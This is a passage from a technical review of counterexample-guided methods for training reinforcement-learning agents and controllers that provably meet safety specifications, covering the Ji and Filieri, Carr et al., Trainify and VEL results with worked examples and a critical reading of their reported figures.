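The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the discounted reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest value, and occasionally it takes a random one. After moving from s to s′ and receiving a reward R, it replaces Q(s, a) with

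(1 − α) Q(s, a) + α ( R + γ max Q(s′, a′) ),

where α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. In continuous environments a neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), estimates these values.

At first the agent does not know which states are unsafe, and it finds out only by entering one, which ends the episode. After every episode, a Bayesian test updates a probability distribution over the agent's failure rate. Training in the real environment stops when the odds that this rate exceeds the permitted bound λ are higher than a chosen factor. Ji and Filieri set the factor to 1 in all four of their experiments, so once there are at least 50 samples, training stops if an excessive failure rate is more likely than not. If the test starts from a uniform distribution and λ is 20%, ten failures in 50 episodes are enough to stop training, and nine are not.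 The test is sensitive enough that bad luck can stop training even when the policy is acceptable, but such a false alarm only uses some extra computation and causes no accidents.

The program now turns the recorded runs into a finite abstraction. It covers every unsafe state found so far with boxes, which may include only a small share of the visited safe states (5% in three environments, 15% in the fourth). It then merges neighbouring regions that have the same label and nearly the same transition probabilities, which it estimates by counting transitions in the recorded runs. The abstraction may count a safe state as unsafe, but never a known unsafe state as safe. States that the agent has not visited count as safe.

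The verifier looks for the smallest part of this abstraction, or submodel, in which some policy breaks the bound. Ji and Filieri write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each transition has one such variable, which determines whether it belongs to the submodel, and others select at most one action in each state. For each state s, another variable, p(s), represents the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s. The averaging rule from the hand-worked chain sets the upper limit on p(s), with omitted transitions contributing nothing. The solver minimises the size of the submodel while keeping p at the initial state above λ.

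Actions with high Q-values add less to the size, which steers the solver towards violations that the agent is likely to commit. This matters because the PCTL bound on a model with open choices covers every policy, including one that goes straight to the nearest hazard, and the agent would learn little from a counterexample showing that. To obtain further counterexamples, the program forbids some of the transitions already selected and solves the problem again.

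A small example shows what the agent learns from one of these submodels. Suppose that moving right from the start leads to a cell beside a hole with probability 0.8 and otherwise to safety. From that cell, the agent falls in with probability 0.5 if it moves right again and 0.1 if it moves up. Moving right twice has a risk of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which exceeds a bound of 0.2, while moving right and then up has a risk of 0.08. The counterexample therefore consists of the two moves right.

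In the simulation, the agent makes these moves, draws their outcomes from its recorded transitions, and receives a penalty, such as −1, when it falls into the hole. If Q was 0.5 for moving right from the cell beside the hole and α is 0.5, one fall lowers it to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.25. If moving up from that cell has a value of 0.3, the agent then prefers to move up. The first move to the right still has a high value because its update uses the best action available in the next cell. The penalty spreads back to earlier moves only when all the actions in a state have low values.

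This uses counterexamples more precisely than CEGAL does, which reduces a set of failing paths to their average feature totals. But each submodel contains only one action per state, and a simulated run continues until it reaches an unsafe state or the program finds no matching transition in its records. The agent therefore learns what to avoid, but has to discover a good alternative in the real environment. It returns there after the practice, and the Bayesian test restarts.

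### What the 40.3% headline means

Ji and Filieri tested the method in four environments and averaged the results over ten runs. In DiscreteGrid, the agent has to visit two goals in order, and each action has a 15% chance of sending it in a random direction. HybridGrid has the same layout but a continuous state space and steps of random length. FrozenLake is an 8 × 8 grid with holes, on which the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In MarsRover, a rover crosses a map of a real region of Mars whose hazards are not neatly box-shaped. The merged abstractions were small. They reduced DiscreteGrid from 3,200 states to 30 and FrozenLake from 64 to 50, and they had 41 states for HybridGrid and 149 for MarsRover.

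The plain learner in the table is Q-learning in the two discrete environments and DQN in the two continuous ones. The last two columns are calculated from the safe rates.

| Environment | Safe rate, plain learner | Safe rate, with counterexamples | Rise in safe rate | Fall in violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscreteGrid | 0.299 | 0.572 | 91.3% | 38.9% |
| FrozenLake | 0.339 | 0.443 | 30.7% | 15.7% |
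| HybridGrid | 0.548 | 0.687 | 25.4% | 30.8% |
| MarsRover | 0.681 | 0.775 | 13.8% | 29.5% |
| Mean | | | 40.3% | 28.7% |

The paper's abstract reports an average reduction of 40.3% in safety violations, but the introduction gives the same figure as an increase in the safety rate. The table supports only the introduction. On DiscreteGrid, for example, the safe rate rises from 0.299 to 0.572, a relative increase of 91.3%, while violations fall from 0.701 to 0.428, a reduction of only 38.9%. The relative increase is large because the starting rate is low, and this one environment contributes more than half of the total that averages to 40.3%. Without it, the mean increase is 23.3%. A fall in violations of about 29% is still useful.

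The second headline figure is the method's 29.1% mean rise in the safe rate compared with logically constrained reinforcement learning (LCRL), which adjusts the reward during training to encourage runs that satisfy an LTL formula. The mean covers the two discrete environments, with rises of 47.8% on DiscreteGrid and 10.5% on FrozenLake. Violations fell by an average of 18.6% across the same two environments.

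All the safe rates are cumulative over training, so they include failures from the first episodes, when the agent knew nothing about its surroundings. None of the rates in the table reaches the required minimum of 65% on FrozenLake and 80% elsewhere, but the final policies may still have been safe. On DiscreteGrid, the method's rate passed the threshold much sooner than the other methods' rates did, and the method needed no more offline practice after the first 1,000 episodes. But Ji and Filieri don't report the risk of the final policies separately, so the experiments only measure safety during training.

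Safety improved with little loss of reward. Average reward rose slightly in three environments and fell from 0.947 to 0.86 on MarsRover. The optimisation was also quick, taking an average of 0.08 seconds on DiscreteGrid, 0.71 on FrozenLake, 2.31 on HybridGrid and 3.87 on MarsRover. A phase of offline practice used between 6 and 21 counterexamples on average. If each time covers one counterexample, a phase on MarsRover requires about 80 seconds of solving on a laptop.

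The settings that determine when practice starts matter more than those of the practice itself. In further tests on FrozenLake, the safe rate stayed between 40.4% and 45.8% when the penalty and the number of simulated episodes varied. With a Bayes factor of 10, which makes practice start less readily, the rate fell to between 36.8% and 39.6%, below LCRL's 40.1%. The experiments do not include an agent that only replays its recorded accidents with the same penalty, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the verifier's choice of submodel and how much from extra training on failures.

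Ji and Filieri argue that if some policy with the highest possible reward also meets the safety requirement, learning eventually converges to such a policy. The argument requires the agent to keep trying every action occasionally, so it will eventually visit every unsafe state it can reach. If every policy with the highest reward is unsafe, the penalties conflict with the ordinary rewards. The Q-values may then oscillate, and the agent can still eventually settle on an unsafe policy. CEGAL would return its safe initial policy in this case, but this agent has no safe policy to return.

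### When the agent cannot see its state

Ji and Filieri's agent does not know the environment's dynamics, but it can always see which state it is in. *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) deals with the opposite situation, in which the designer has a complete model but the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with an added function that gives an observation for each state. Several states can produce the same observation. For example, a robot that sees only the walls next to it can't tell two similar corridors apart.

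Such a robot may need memory, because the best action can depend on its entire history. For tasks without a time limit, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether a policy exists that meets a given probability bound. Checking a particular policy is much easier if it uses finite memory. Such a policy, called a finite-state controller, has a fixed number of memory nodes, and the current node and observation determine the next action and the next node. Combined with the POMDP, it yields an ordinary Markov chain, which a model checker can analyse in polynomial time. It therefore makes sense to have a learner propose a policy and a verifier check it.

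The learner is a recurrent neural network, a type of network that carries information from one step of a sequence to the next. The loop of Carr and colleagues works as follows:

1. Ignore the limits on observation and compute a policy that satisfies the specification when the agent can see every state.
2. Generate paths with this policy, replace the states by their observations, and train the network to predict the actions.
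3. Query the network for each observation and record the probabilities it gives to the actions. The result is a randomised policy without memory. To add memory, a person first designs the rule by which the controller changes nodes, for instance whenever an observation repeats, and the network then supplies action probabilities for each pair of node and observation.
4. Check the resulting Markov chain with PRISM or Storm, another probabilistic model checker.
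5. If the policy fails, find the critical states and improve the choices that lead to them.
6. Generate new paths that start from the critical states, retrain the network on them and return to step 3.

The policy computed in step 1 replaces the human expert as the network's teacher. It has access to states that the network never observes.

A state is critical if the risk of violating the specification from that state exceeds a threshold, which can differ from the bound in the specification. A decision is critical if the policy gives some probability to an action that can lead directly to a critical state. Carr and colleagues call the set of critical decisions the counterexample, but it does not prove a violation, because the set can be non-empty even when the policy satisfies the specification. The set identifies which decisions the learner should try to improve, and the model checker determines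 separately whether the bound holds.

The repair in step 5 is a linear program, solved for one observation at a time. It chooses new action probabilities that maximize the success probability in the worst state with that observation. To keep the problem small, it holds success probabilities from the next state onward fixed.

Suppose two cells, X and Y, look identical to a robot. From X, the robot succeeds with probability 1 if it goes left and 0.2 if it goes right. From Y, the probabilities are 0.4 for left and 0.8 for right. If the robot always goes left, its lowest success probability is 0.4, from Y. If it goes left with probability q, it succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.8q from X and 0.8 − 0.4q from Y. The lower of the two is highest at q = 0.5, where both are 0.6.

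This raises the worst case from 0.4 to 0.6, but the policy as a whole may get worse. If the robot is in X nine times out of ten, its overall chance of success falls from 0.94 to 0.6. Carr and colleagues claim only a local improvement, so the new policy has to be model-checked to find out whether the change helped overall. Memory would help much more than randomness here, because a controller that remembered which cell it was in could succeed with probability 1 from X and 0.8 from Y.

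### How well the critical-state method scales

Carr and colleagues' main experiment is a navigation task on a square grid with fixed obstacles and one that moves at random. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and must reach a target without a collision. They compare their method with PRISM-POMDP, which approximates the agent's belief, the probability the agent assigns to each possible state. Both programs had 12 gigabytes of memory and 100,000 seconds to run. The new method always ran for ten rounds and tried to maximise the probability of success, instead of stopping once a policy met some bound.

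| Grid | States | Success, Carr and colleagues | Time (s) | Success, PRISM-POMDP | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 333 | 0.74 | 14 | 0.84 | 74 |
| 4 × 4 | 1,088 | 0.82 | 23 | 0.93 | 1,035 |
| 4 × 4, four memory nodes | 26,741 | 0.92 | 59 | – | – |
| 5 × 5 | 2,725 | 0.91 | 34 | Out of memory | – |
| 10 × 10 | 49,060 | 0.79 | 823 | Out of memory | – |
| 10 × 10, four memory nodes | 950,101 | 0.85 | 1,489 | – | – |
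| 30 × 30 | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 25,191 | Out of memory | – |
| 40 × 40 | – | Timed out | – | Out of memory | – |

PRISM-POMDP found better policies on the two smallest grids but could not handle the 5 × 5 grid. On the 4 × 4 grid, the learned policy with four memory nodes was nearly as good as PRISM-POMDP's. But on the 10 × 10 grid, increasing the memory to eight nodes lowered success from 0.85 to 0.81, probably because the larger controller was harder to train. For grids of 15 × 15 and above, the training paths came from a 10 × 10 grid, since computing the teacher's policy for the full environment would have taken too long. The model checker still evaluated the resulting policy on the full grid.

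The abstract claims an improvement of "up to three orders of magnitude" in both solving times and model sizes. The claim about size holds in this task, where the largest model is about 3,700 times as large as the largest one PRISM-POMDP could solve. Support for the claim about time is less clear, because the greatest speed-up where both the new method and a competitor finished was about 60-fold, on a maze that PRISM-POMDP solved in 4,111 seconds and the new method in 68. The new method's policy for that maze was also worse, with an expected cost of 14.4 compared with 13.0.

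The method did poorly on RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot must find out which rocks are valuable. On the smallest version, a conventional POMDP solver found a better policy about 80 times faster. On the largest, the solver took far longer than the method but still found a better policy. Carr and colleagues explain that checking a rock never appeared in the training data. A teacher that sees every state has no reason to check a rock, so it can't demonstrate how to gather information. The linear program is unlikely to find this action either, because checking a rock has no value unless the policy already acts on the result.

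Carr and colleagues show that, for a navigation task on a 6 × 6 grid, the number of critical states falls as the success probability rises over successive rounds. They do not compare this with retraining on paths from randomly chosen states, so, as with Ji and Filieri's experiments, it is unclear how much the counterexamples contributed.

### What the two designs need

The counterexamples differ because the agents lack different things. Ji and Filieri's agent has no model, so a submodel lets it practise without causing accidents. The agent must still have real accidents before the abstraction contains any unsafe states, and someone or something must label those states when the agent enters them. The counterexample also comes from an estimated model, so it may be wrong about the environment.

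Carr and colleagues simulate everything in a model they already have, so training causes no accidents. They only need to know where to change the policy, so a list of states is enough. A passed check proves that the extracted controller meets the specification on the given POMDP, but it doesn't prove this for the network, whose actions may differ from the controller's. Their method needs all the transition probabilities, the observation function and, in this version, a person who can design a suitable memory. A follow-up, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), removes the last requirement by extracting the memory structure from the network.

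### Returning paths or whole environments

More recent methods for POMDPs use other forms of counterexample. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) returns to sets of failing paths but uses them to correct individual decisions. A planning program recommends an action for any history of observations, and a learning algorithm generalises from these recommendations to a finite-state controller. If Storm finds that the controller exceeds the permitted risk, it returns a set of unsafe paths whose total probability is above that limit. Any policy within the limit must depart from at least one of these paths, since a policy that chose the same actions along all of them would also exceed it. The algorithm therefore searches the paths for a point where the controller and the planner choose different actions, and uses it to refine the controller.

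In their example, a robot sees only the colour of its cell and must stay on a small grid with probability above 0.7. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. The first controller always moves right, so it leaves the grid within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The planner would have turned upwards on the fourth move. After learning this, the controller has four memory nodes and keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9³, or about 0.73.

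Every controller the method returns has a proof for the given model, but the search can fail. If the planner follows an unsafe policy, there may be no disagreement to find. On random 20 × 20 grids, the method never reached a safety threshold of 0.5 in five attempts, while PAYNT, a program that searches directly for small controllers, succeeded in four. When the method did succeed on random grids, it did so in the first round, before it had used any counterexamples. Counterexamples mattered in harder tasks. In a card-guessing game that PAYNT could not solve within ten minutes, Chakraborty and colleagues obtained a controller with 356 nodes after nine rounds and 225 seconds. Storm's planner solved the same game almost at once, which supports their view that the method belongs in a collection of complementary tools.

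A counterexample can also be an entire environment. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) considers a finite family of POMDPs, any of which might be the real one. For instance, an obstacle might stand in one of three places. In each round, a verifier finds the POMDP in which the current controller performs worst, and the learner adjusts the controller's parameters to do better there. The verifier uses similarities between the models to search families of more than 100,000 without checking each one separately. Improving performance in one model can make another the new worst case, so performance doesn't always rise from one round to the next. The algorithm therefore keeps the best controller found so far, which may not be the best possible.

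Computing these adjustments takes too long when the models are large. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a recurrent network by reinforcement learning, extract a controller from it, and add the controller's worst-case model to the set used for further training. Unlike the network of Carr and colleagues, theirs does not imitate a teacher that can see every state. Hudák and colleagues could not get the earlier program to run, so there is no direct comparison.

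On a drone task with 3,200 possible models of up to 44,000 states each, their controllers achieved a typical worst-case success probability of 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the method of Galesloot and colleagues. The older method was limited to a single memory node on this task because larger controllers took too long to compute. It still did slightly better on the two smallest of the seven problems.

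Hudák and colleagues also ran a comparison that the earlier experiments lack. On the drone task, they trained the network either on the worst-case models returned by the verifier or on models chosen at random from the same family. With random models, training was unstable and the extracted controllers had a much lower worst-case value. At least on this task, the improvement came from training on the worst-case models, not just from more training.

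## Can the loop run on neural networks in continuous environments?

So far, every verifier has worked on a finite model, even when the agent's real environment was continuous. A car or a robot arm has real-valued positions and speeds, so it has infinitely many states. Dividing each variable's range into intervals gives a finite model in which each combination of intervals, called a box, is one state, but the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of variables. The cart-pole has four variables, so 50 intervals for each give 6.25 million boxes. An arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, so even ten intervals for each give a trillion boxes.

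A second difficulty is that a neural network may choose different actions for two points in the same box, so the verifier cannot look up one action for the whole box. Reachability analysis avoids the list of boxes. It starts from the region of possible initial states and computes, step by step, a region that contains every state the agent could reach. These regions have simple shapes, so they are usually larger than the true sets of reachable states. Each step starts from the previous step's enlarged region, so the excess can grow until the region overlaps an obstacle that no real run would hit.

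The computation is also slow. Wang and Zhu report in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* that for a system with two variables and a two-layer network, one analysis of 120 steps took more than 100 seconds with either of two leading tools. A training loop would need such an analysis for every candidate policy. Researchers have therefore searched for violations without attempting a proof, trained the network on boxes from the start, or replaced the network with something easier to verify.

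### Turning the formula into a loss

A neural network learns by changing its parameters in small steps that reduce a number called the loss. A true-or-false verdict gives no direction for these steps, but the size of a violation does. In *Elaborating on Learned Demonstrations with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2020) use the size of the violation to let a person demonstrate a movement to a robot and then correct it with an LTL formula.

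The loss of a basic condition a ≤ b is max(a − b, 0), the amount by which the condition fails. "And" takes the larger of two losses and "or" the smaller. For the temporal operators,

loss(always φ) = the maximum of loss(φ) over all time steps

loss(eventually φ) = the minimum of loss(φ) over all time steps.

The loss swaps the maximum and minimum used in robustness, because it measures violation instead of satisfaction. In the earlier example, the robot must stay at least 1 unit from an obstacle and come within 1 unit of its goal. Obstacle distances of 3, 2 and 0.4 give losses of 0, 0 and 0.6, and "always" takes the maximum, 0.6. Goal distances of 4, 2 and 0.8 give losses of 3, 1 and 0, and "eventually" takes the minimum, 0. The loss for the whole requirement is the larger of the two results, 0.6. Unlike robustness, the loss stops at zero, so a wider margin doesn't lower it further.

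An exact maximum has no gradient where two values tie, so Innes and Ramamoorthy replace it with the smooth function γ ln(Σ exp(xᵢ/γ)), and replace the minimum in the same way. The guarantee that the formula holds when the loss is zero then applies only in the limit as γ approaches 0. In the experiments, γ is 0.005 and a movement has 100 points, so the smooth minimum can be up to 0.005 × ln 100, or about 0.023, below the true one. A loss of zero therefore doesn't strictly prove that an "eventually" requirement holds.

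The network receives the starting position and the positions of nearby objects. It outputs the weights of a dynamic movement primitive, a set of equations that pull the robot's hand towards its goal along a path whose shape depends on the weights. Training minimises the average squared distance from the demonstration plus the loss of the formula. This only covers the inputs in the training data, so Innes and Ramamoorthy add a search for nearby inputs that cause a violation:

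1. Take a demonstration and choose a random input within a distance ε of the original in every coordinate, for instance by moving the objects slightly.
2. Generate the movement for this input, and change the input in the direction that reduces the loss of the negated formula. Repeat this ten times, moving the input back into range whenever it leaves.
3. Keep the resulting input fixed, and change the network's parameters to reduce the distance from the demonstration plus the loss of the original formula on the new input.

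The second step replaces the verifier in the loop, but it is falsification rather than verification, since ten gradient steps can easily miss a violation. The negated formula also has a loss of about zero on any input that breaks the rule, so once the search has found a violation, there is hardly any gradient towards a worse one.

### How much did the search add?

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested the method on curves in a unit square. The "avoid" task requires the curve to keep away from an obstacle, "patrol" requires it to visit two objects, "steady" requires it to stay within a horizontal band, and "slow" requires it to obey a speed limit. For each task, they trained on 100 demonstrations and measured the formula's average loss on 20 new inputs.

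| Task | No formula | Formula, training data only | Formula and adversarial search | Further reduction from the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 0.0605 | 0.0272 | 0.0192 | 29% |
| Patrol | 0.1390 | 0.0413 | 0.0369 | 11% |
| Steady | 0.0286 | 0.0022 | 0.0002 | about 90% |
| Slow | 0.0089 | 0.0070 | 0.0069 | 1% |

This experiment is more informative than most on CEGAL because the column for training data only separates the effect of the formula from that of the counterexamples. In every task, at least four-fifths of the total improvement came from adding the formula to the loss. The counterexample search removed less than a third of the remaining loss on "avoid", "patrol" and "slow". Its advantage was typically largest early in training, and by the later rounds the two methods had nearly the same loss.

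The exception is "Steady", where the search reduced the remaining loss by about 90%. Innes and Ramamoorthy suggest that the demonstrations rarely crossed the edges of the band, so the training data contained few examples of this mistake. If they are right, a search for counterexamples is most useful when the training data contain few violations of the rule. But ε was only 0.01, so the search stayed close to the demonstrations. The results are also average losses, so we can't tell how many of the 20 test movements satisfied their formula.

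In a separate experiment, they adapted one demonstration at a time. The loss on "avoid" fell from 0.0695 to 0.0003, but the loss on "slow" fell only from 0.0098 to 0.0090. The paper nevertheless describes the violations as almost completely removed in all four tasks.

They also used the method on a PR-2, a two-armed research robot, to pour rubber ducks from a cup into a container. The person controlling it remotely tended to tip the cup too early, so the researchers added a rule against tipping it until it was close to the container. The loss fell from 0.0833 to 0.0038. The robot kept the cup steadier, but it also moved the cup to the container sooner, so the rule applied to less of the movement. This satisfies the formula, but it may not satisfy the intention, depending on why the person wanted the cup upright.

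### A wider search, and a correction while driving

In *Semi-Supervised Trajectory-Feedback Controller Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Leung and Pavone (2022) search the whole range of starting states and obstacle layouts. In their main experiment, a simulated car has to stay in one region for eight time steps at less than 2 metres per second, then drive to a goal and remain there at less than 0.5 metres per second, avoiding an obstacle throughout. The policy is a recurrent network because the right action depends on whether the car has already completed its stay in the first region.

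The loss is −ρ when the robustness ρ is negative and −0.01ρ when it is positive. A trajectory with robustness −0.5 adds 0.5 to the loss, while one with robustness 0.5 subtracts only 0.005. Training therefore focuses on removing violations but still slightly rewards wider margins. A second loss term keeps the network close to 32 demonstrations that a person recorded with a game controller.

After an initial period of training, Leung and Pavone's program samples random starts and layouts and keeps those for which the car breaks the specification. It adds these counterexamples to a fresh random sample and trains the network again. Robustness rose with the number of these rounds, but each round also added training time, so the rise may not be due to the counterexamples alone.

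Without the demonstrations, the network learned to pass the obstacle only on the right, and it missed the first region whenever that region was on the left. The counterexamples could reveal this failure but did not correct it, because a gradient step makes only a small change and passing on the other side requires a very different route.

After five rounds, the car satisfied the specification in 91 of 100 random trials. Leung and Pavone say their training isn't guaranteed to remove every violation, so they added a correction that runs while the car is driving. At each step, a program simulates the rest of the trip, and if the expected robustness is negative, it adjusts the last layers of the network by up to three gradient steps. With this correction, the car succeeded in all 100 trials. This result is still only an estimate of the success rate, since a controller that fails 3% of the time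 would have about a 5% chance of passing all 100.

One simulation of the trip took about 100 milliseconds, and fewer than 0.5% of the steps took more than 300 milliseconds. A competing method that directly optimised the car's future actions succeeded in 93% of trials, but about 10% of its steps took a second or more.

### Training on boxes

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) obtains a proof by changing the network's input. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state, rather than the exact state, so a system with n variables needs 2n inputs. Every state in a box then leads to the same action, which the verifier finds by running the network once per box. The network's size does not affect the rest of the verification.

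They write specifications in ACTL, a logic in which every temporal operator follows the symbol A, meaning "on all paths". AF (p > 0.45) means that on every path the car's position p eventually exceeds 0.45, and AG (|θ| ≤ π/2) means that on every path a pendulum's angle θ stays within 90° of upright. ACTL has no probabilities. They chose it because the finite model includes every path the real system can take, so a formula that holds on all paths of the model also holds on all real paths. The model may also contain paths that the real system can't take, so a statement that some good path exists could be true of the model but false of the real system.

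The method needs known, deterministic dynamics. It works as follows:

1. Divide the state space into coarse boxes and train the network on them with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.
2. For each box the agent can reach, compute a new box that contains every possible next state, and draw an arrow to each existing box that it overlaps.
3. Check the formula on the resulting graph, and stop if it holds.
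4. If it fails, cut each box where it fails in half along the variables that appear in the formula, then continue training on the finer boxes.

Their mountain-car example shows how the second step works. If the box has position between 0 and 0.2 and velocity between 0 and 0.02, and the network outputs the action 0.001, a push to the right, then the next position is p + v, which lies between 0 and 0.22. The next velocity is v + 0.001 − 0.0025 cos(3p), which lies between about −0.0015 and 0.0189. (The paper gives a different velocity range, which does not follow from this formula.) The new box overlaps the old one, so the graph has an arrow from the old box to itself.

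This arrow alone makes "eventually reach the hilltop" fail, because the graph now contains a path that stays in the box forever. No real car could follow that path, because gravity is stronger than the engine here. The car's velocity falls by at least 0.001 at each step, so it must leave the box within about 19 steps. The counterexample is therefore spurious, but Jin and colleagues don't check for this and split the box anyway. The split adds extra rounds of training and may give the network more detailed information about its surroundings.

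Splitting the box doesn't help here because the formula mentions only position, so the program divides only the position range, into 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A car at velocity 0 doesn't change its position during the step, and a car at velocity 0.02 is still moving right afterwards. The new box covers every combination of these positions and velocities, so it still overlaps the half it came from, however narrow that half is. The proof can succeed only if the network learns to avoid such slow boxes or if the initial grid is finer in velocity.

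### How well Trainify's proofs scale

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six control tasks, including the mountain car, the cart-pole and a pendulum. They used networks of different sizes and up to two formulas per task, for a total of 16 combinations. Trainify verified all 16. They also trained networks conventionally and checked them with Verisig 2.0, a reachability tool, which verified eight of the 16.

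The difference reflects the verifiers more than the policies. Verisig did not support the type of formula in six of the remaining cases, and its result was inconclusive in the other two. Simulation found violations in both inconclusive cases and in one of the unsupported ones. In the other five, the conventional policies never failed in simulation, so they may have been as safe as Trainify's, though this was not proved.

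The table compares verification times in seconds. B1 is a standard test system with two variables, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm. A network size of 2 × 16 means two hidden layers of 16 neurons each.

| Task | Network | Trainify | Conventional training, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 | 45.5 |
| Mountain car, reach the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 | 3,709 |
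| B1, reach the target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 | 4.6 |
| B1, reach the target | 2 × 100 | 66 | 28.2 |
| Tora, stay within limits | 3 × 100 | 1,132 | 1,271 |
| Tora, stay within limits | 3 × 200 | 1,242 | 6,829 |

Enlarging the mountain-car network increased Verisig's time about 80-fold but barely changed Trainify's. Trainify was slower on B1, however, where the network is small and the boxes account for most of the computation. Each cart-pole check took 3,266 seconds, and neither the cart-pole nor Tora has more than four variables. Training on boxes also made each round about 3% longer on the mountain car and roughly twice as long on Tora.

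The boxes did little harm to performance. Across ten pairs of task and network, Trainify's policies earned more reward than the conventional ones in four, the same in four and slightly less in two. They also lost reward more slowly as Jin and colleagues added noise to the observed state, because a small error often leaves the observed state in the same box and so doesn't change the action.

The experiments don't compare splitting boxes using counterexamples with using a fine uniform grid or splitting boxes at random. With any of the three methods, the proofs would come from the boxes and the exhaustive check. The experiments therefore show that one can train a network on boxes and verify it, but not how much the counterexamples reduced the number of boxes.

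### Replacing the network with a short program

Wang and Zhu obtain a proof without a grid by learning a policy that is easier to analyse. Their tool, VEL, trains a programmatic controller, which is a short program that uses conditions to choose between simple linear rules. For example, to steer a system round an obstacle, one rule can push it away from the obstacle until a condition on the state becomes true, and then another rule brings it to the target.

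The verifier is Flow*, a reachability tool that computes a region of states for every time interval, including the moments between actions. VEL measures the loss on these regions instead of on individual runs. For a target, the loss is the greatest distance from any point in the final region to the target. For a safety rule, it is the worst violation by any point in any region. Since the regions contain every reachable state, a loss of zero proves that every run meets the requirement.

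A positive loss can mean either that the policy is unsafe or that the regions are too large, and VEL reduces the loss in both cases. This can make a correct policy provable, as a toy example shows. Suppose a position x starts between 0.8 and 1.2, the policy changes it by −kx, and it must end up below 0.7. With k = 0.5 the position halves, so it ends between 0.4 and 0.6 and the policy is correct. But a crude verifier might compute the range of kx, which is 0.4 to 0.6, and subtract it from the range of x as if the two were unrelated. This gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8, whose upper end is 0.1 above the limit.

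The learner can now try slightly different values of k. At k = 0.45 the loss is 0.14, and at k = 0.55 it is 0.06, so k should increase. At k = 0.65 the verifier computes a range of 0.02 to 0.68, and the proof succeeds. Flow* tracks such dependencies far better than this, but its errors still accumulate over many steps.

VEL estimates the direction of improvement in the same way, because Flow* provides no gradient. It adds random noise to all the program's parameters, subtracts the same noise from their original values, compares the two losses, and averages over several noise samples. Each sample requires two verifier runs, so the method is practical only if a run is short.

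Wang and Zhu tested VEL on 14 benchmarks and obtained a verified program for each. Seven programs passed their first check after ordinary reinforcement learning, so they never entered the loop. The other seven performed satisfactorily in tests, and Wang and Zhu attribute their failed checks solely to approximation errors in the verification. The whole loop took 2 to 196 seconds for these seven. The verifier's feedback was necessary to verify them, but there is no sign that it made the policies safer in practice.

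The speed comes largely from the form of the policy. For adaptive cruise control, the final check of VEL's program took 5.6 seconds, while Verisig needed 1,512 seconds for a neural network on the same task. The mountain car was an exception, where the program took 233 seconds and the network 52. Verisig and another tool, ReachNN*, both failed to verify networks for four of the 14 benchmarks. These results explain why Wang and Zhu keep neural networks out of the loop, though they don't intend them as a comparison of the tools, since the policies differ. VEL can also fail to find a proof, because the search may settle on parameters with a positive loss.

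### Certificates that hold for all time

Reachability analysis normally covers a fixed number of steps. To prove that an agent is safe for ever, one can look for a certificate, a function that allows a verifier to check a single step and draw a conclusion about all of them. A barrier certificate B gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

- B is at most 0 in every initial state.
- B is above 0 in every unsafe state.
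- If B is at most 0 in some state, it is also at most 0 in the next state.

An agent that starts in the set where B is at most 0 can then never leave it, so it never reaches an unsafe state. A similar certificate for "eventually" is a function that is never negative and falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the agent reaches its goal. Because the function can't fall below 0, the agent must eventually reach the goal.

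In a neural certificate, B is a neural network, and the CEGIS loop can train it. The learner fits B to a finite list of states, and a solver searches the whole state space for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to the list and refits B. The solver works with equations and inequalities over real numbers, so it can cover infinitely many states without listing them.

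Suppose the policy produces the one-dimensional dynamics x → −0.5x, the initial states lie between 0 and 1, and states at least 2 away from 0 are unsafe. The learner proposes the interval from 0 to 1 as the set where B is at most 0. This meets the first two conditions, but the solver finds that x = 1 leads to −0.5, outside the interval. The learner then extends the interval to cover −0.5 to 1. Every point in the new interval leads to a point between −0.5 and 0.25, which is also in the interval. This proves the system safe for any number of steps.

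The policy never changed in this example, because the counterexample refuted only the certificate. If the learner fails to find a certificate, the policy may be unsafe, or the learner may have had too few shapes to choose from. A second variant trains the policy together with the certificate, so a counterexample can change either. In both variants the solver has to handle the certificate, the policy and the dynamics at once, which becomes harder as the networks grow.

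### Tasks that repeat for ever

This kind of certificate suits a task like "reach the goal and avoid the obstacle". Wang and Zhu point out in *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* that it doesn't extend easily to tasks where a robot must visit a series of places repeatedly. Their framework, VEL-∞, divides such a task into short subtasks that fit together in a cycle.

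The user writes the specification in a small language with the words "achieve", "ensure", "or" and "repeat", which covers part of LTL. For a car that must shuttle between two hilltops, VEL-∞ creates two subtasks, one for the trip right and one for the trip left. Each has a region where it starts, a region where it must end and a safety rule. If one verified policy takes every state in the first region to the second, and another takes every state in the second region back to the first, these two finite proofs are enough to show that the car can shuttle forever.

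For each subtask, VEL-∞ first trains a neural network by reinforcement learning and estimates how many steps the trip takes. It doesn't verify this network. Instead, it fits a separate linear rule for each time step,

action at step t = W(t) · state + b(t),

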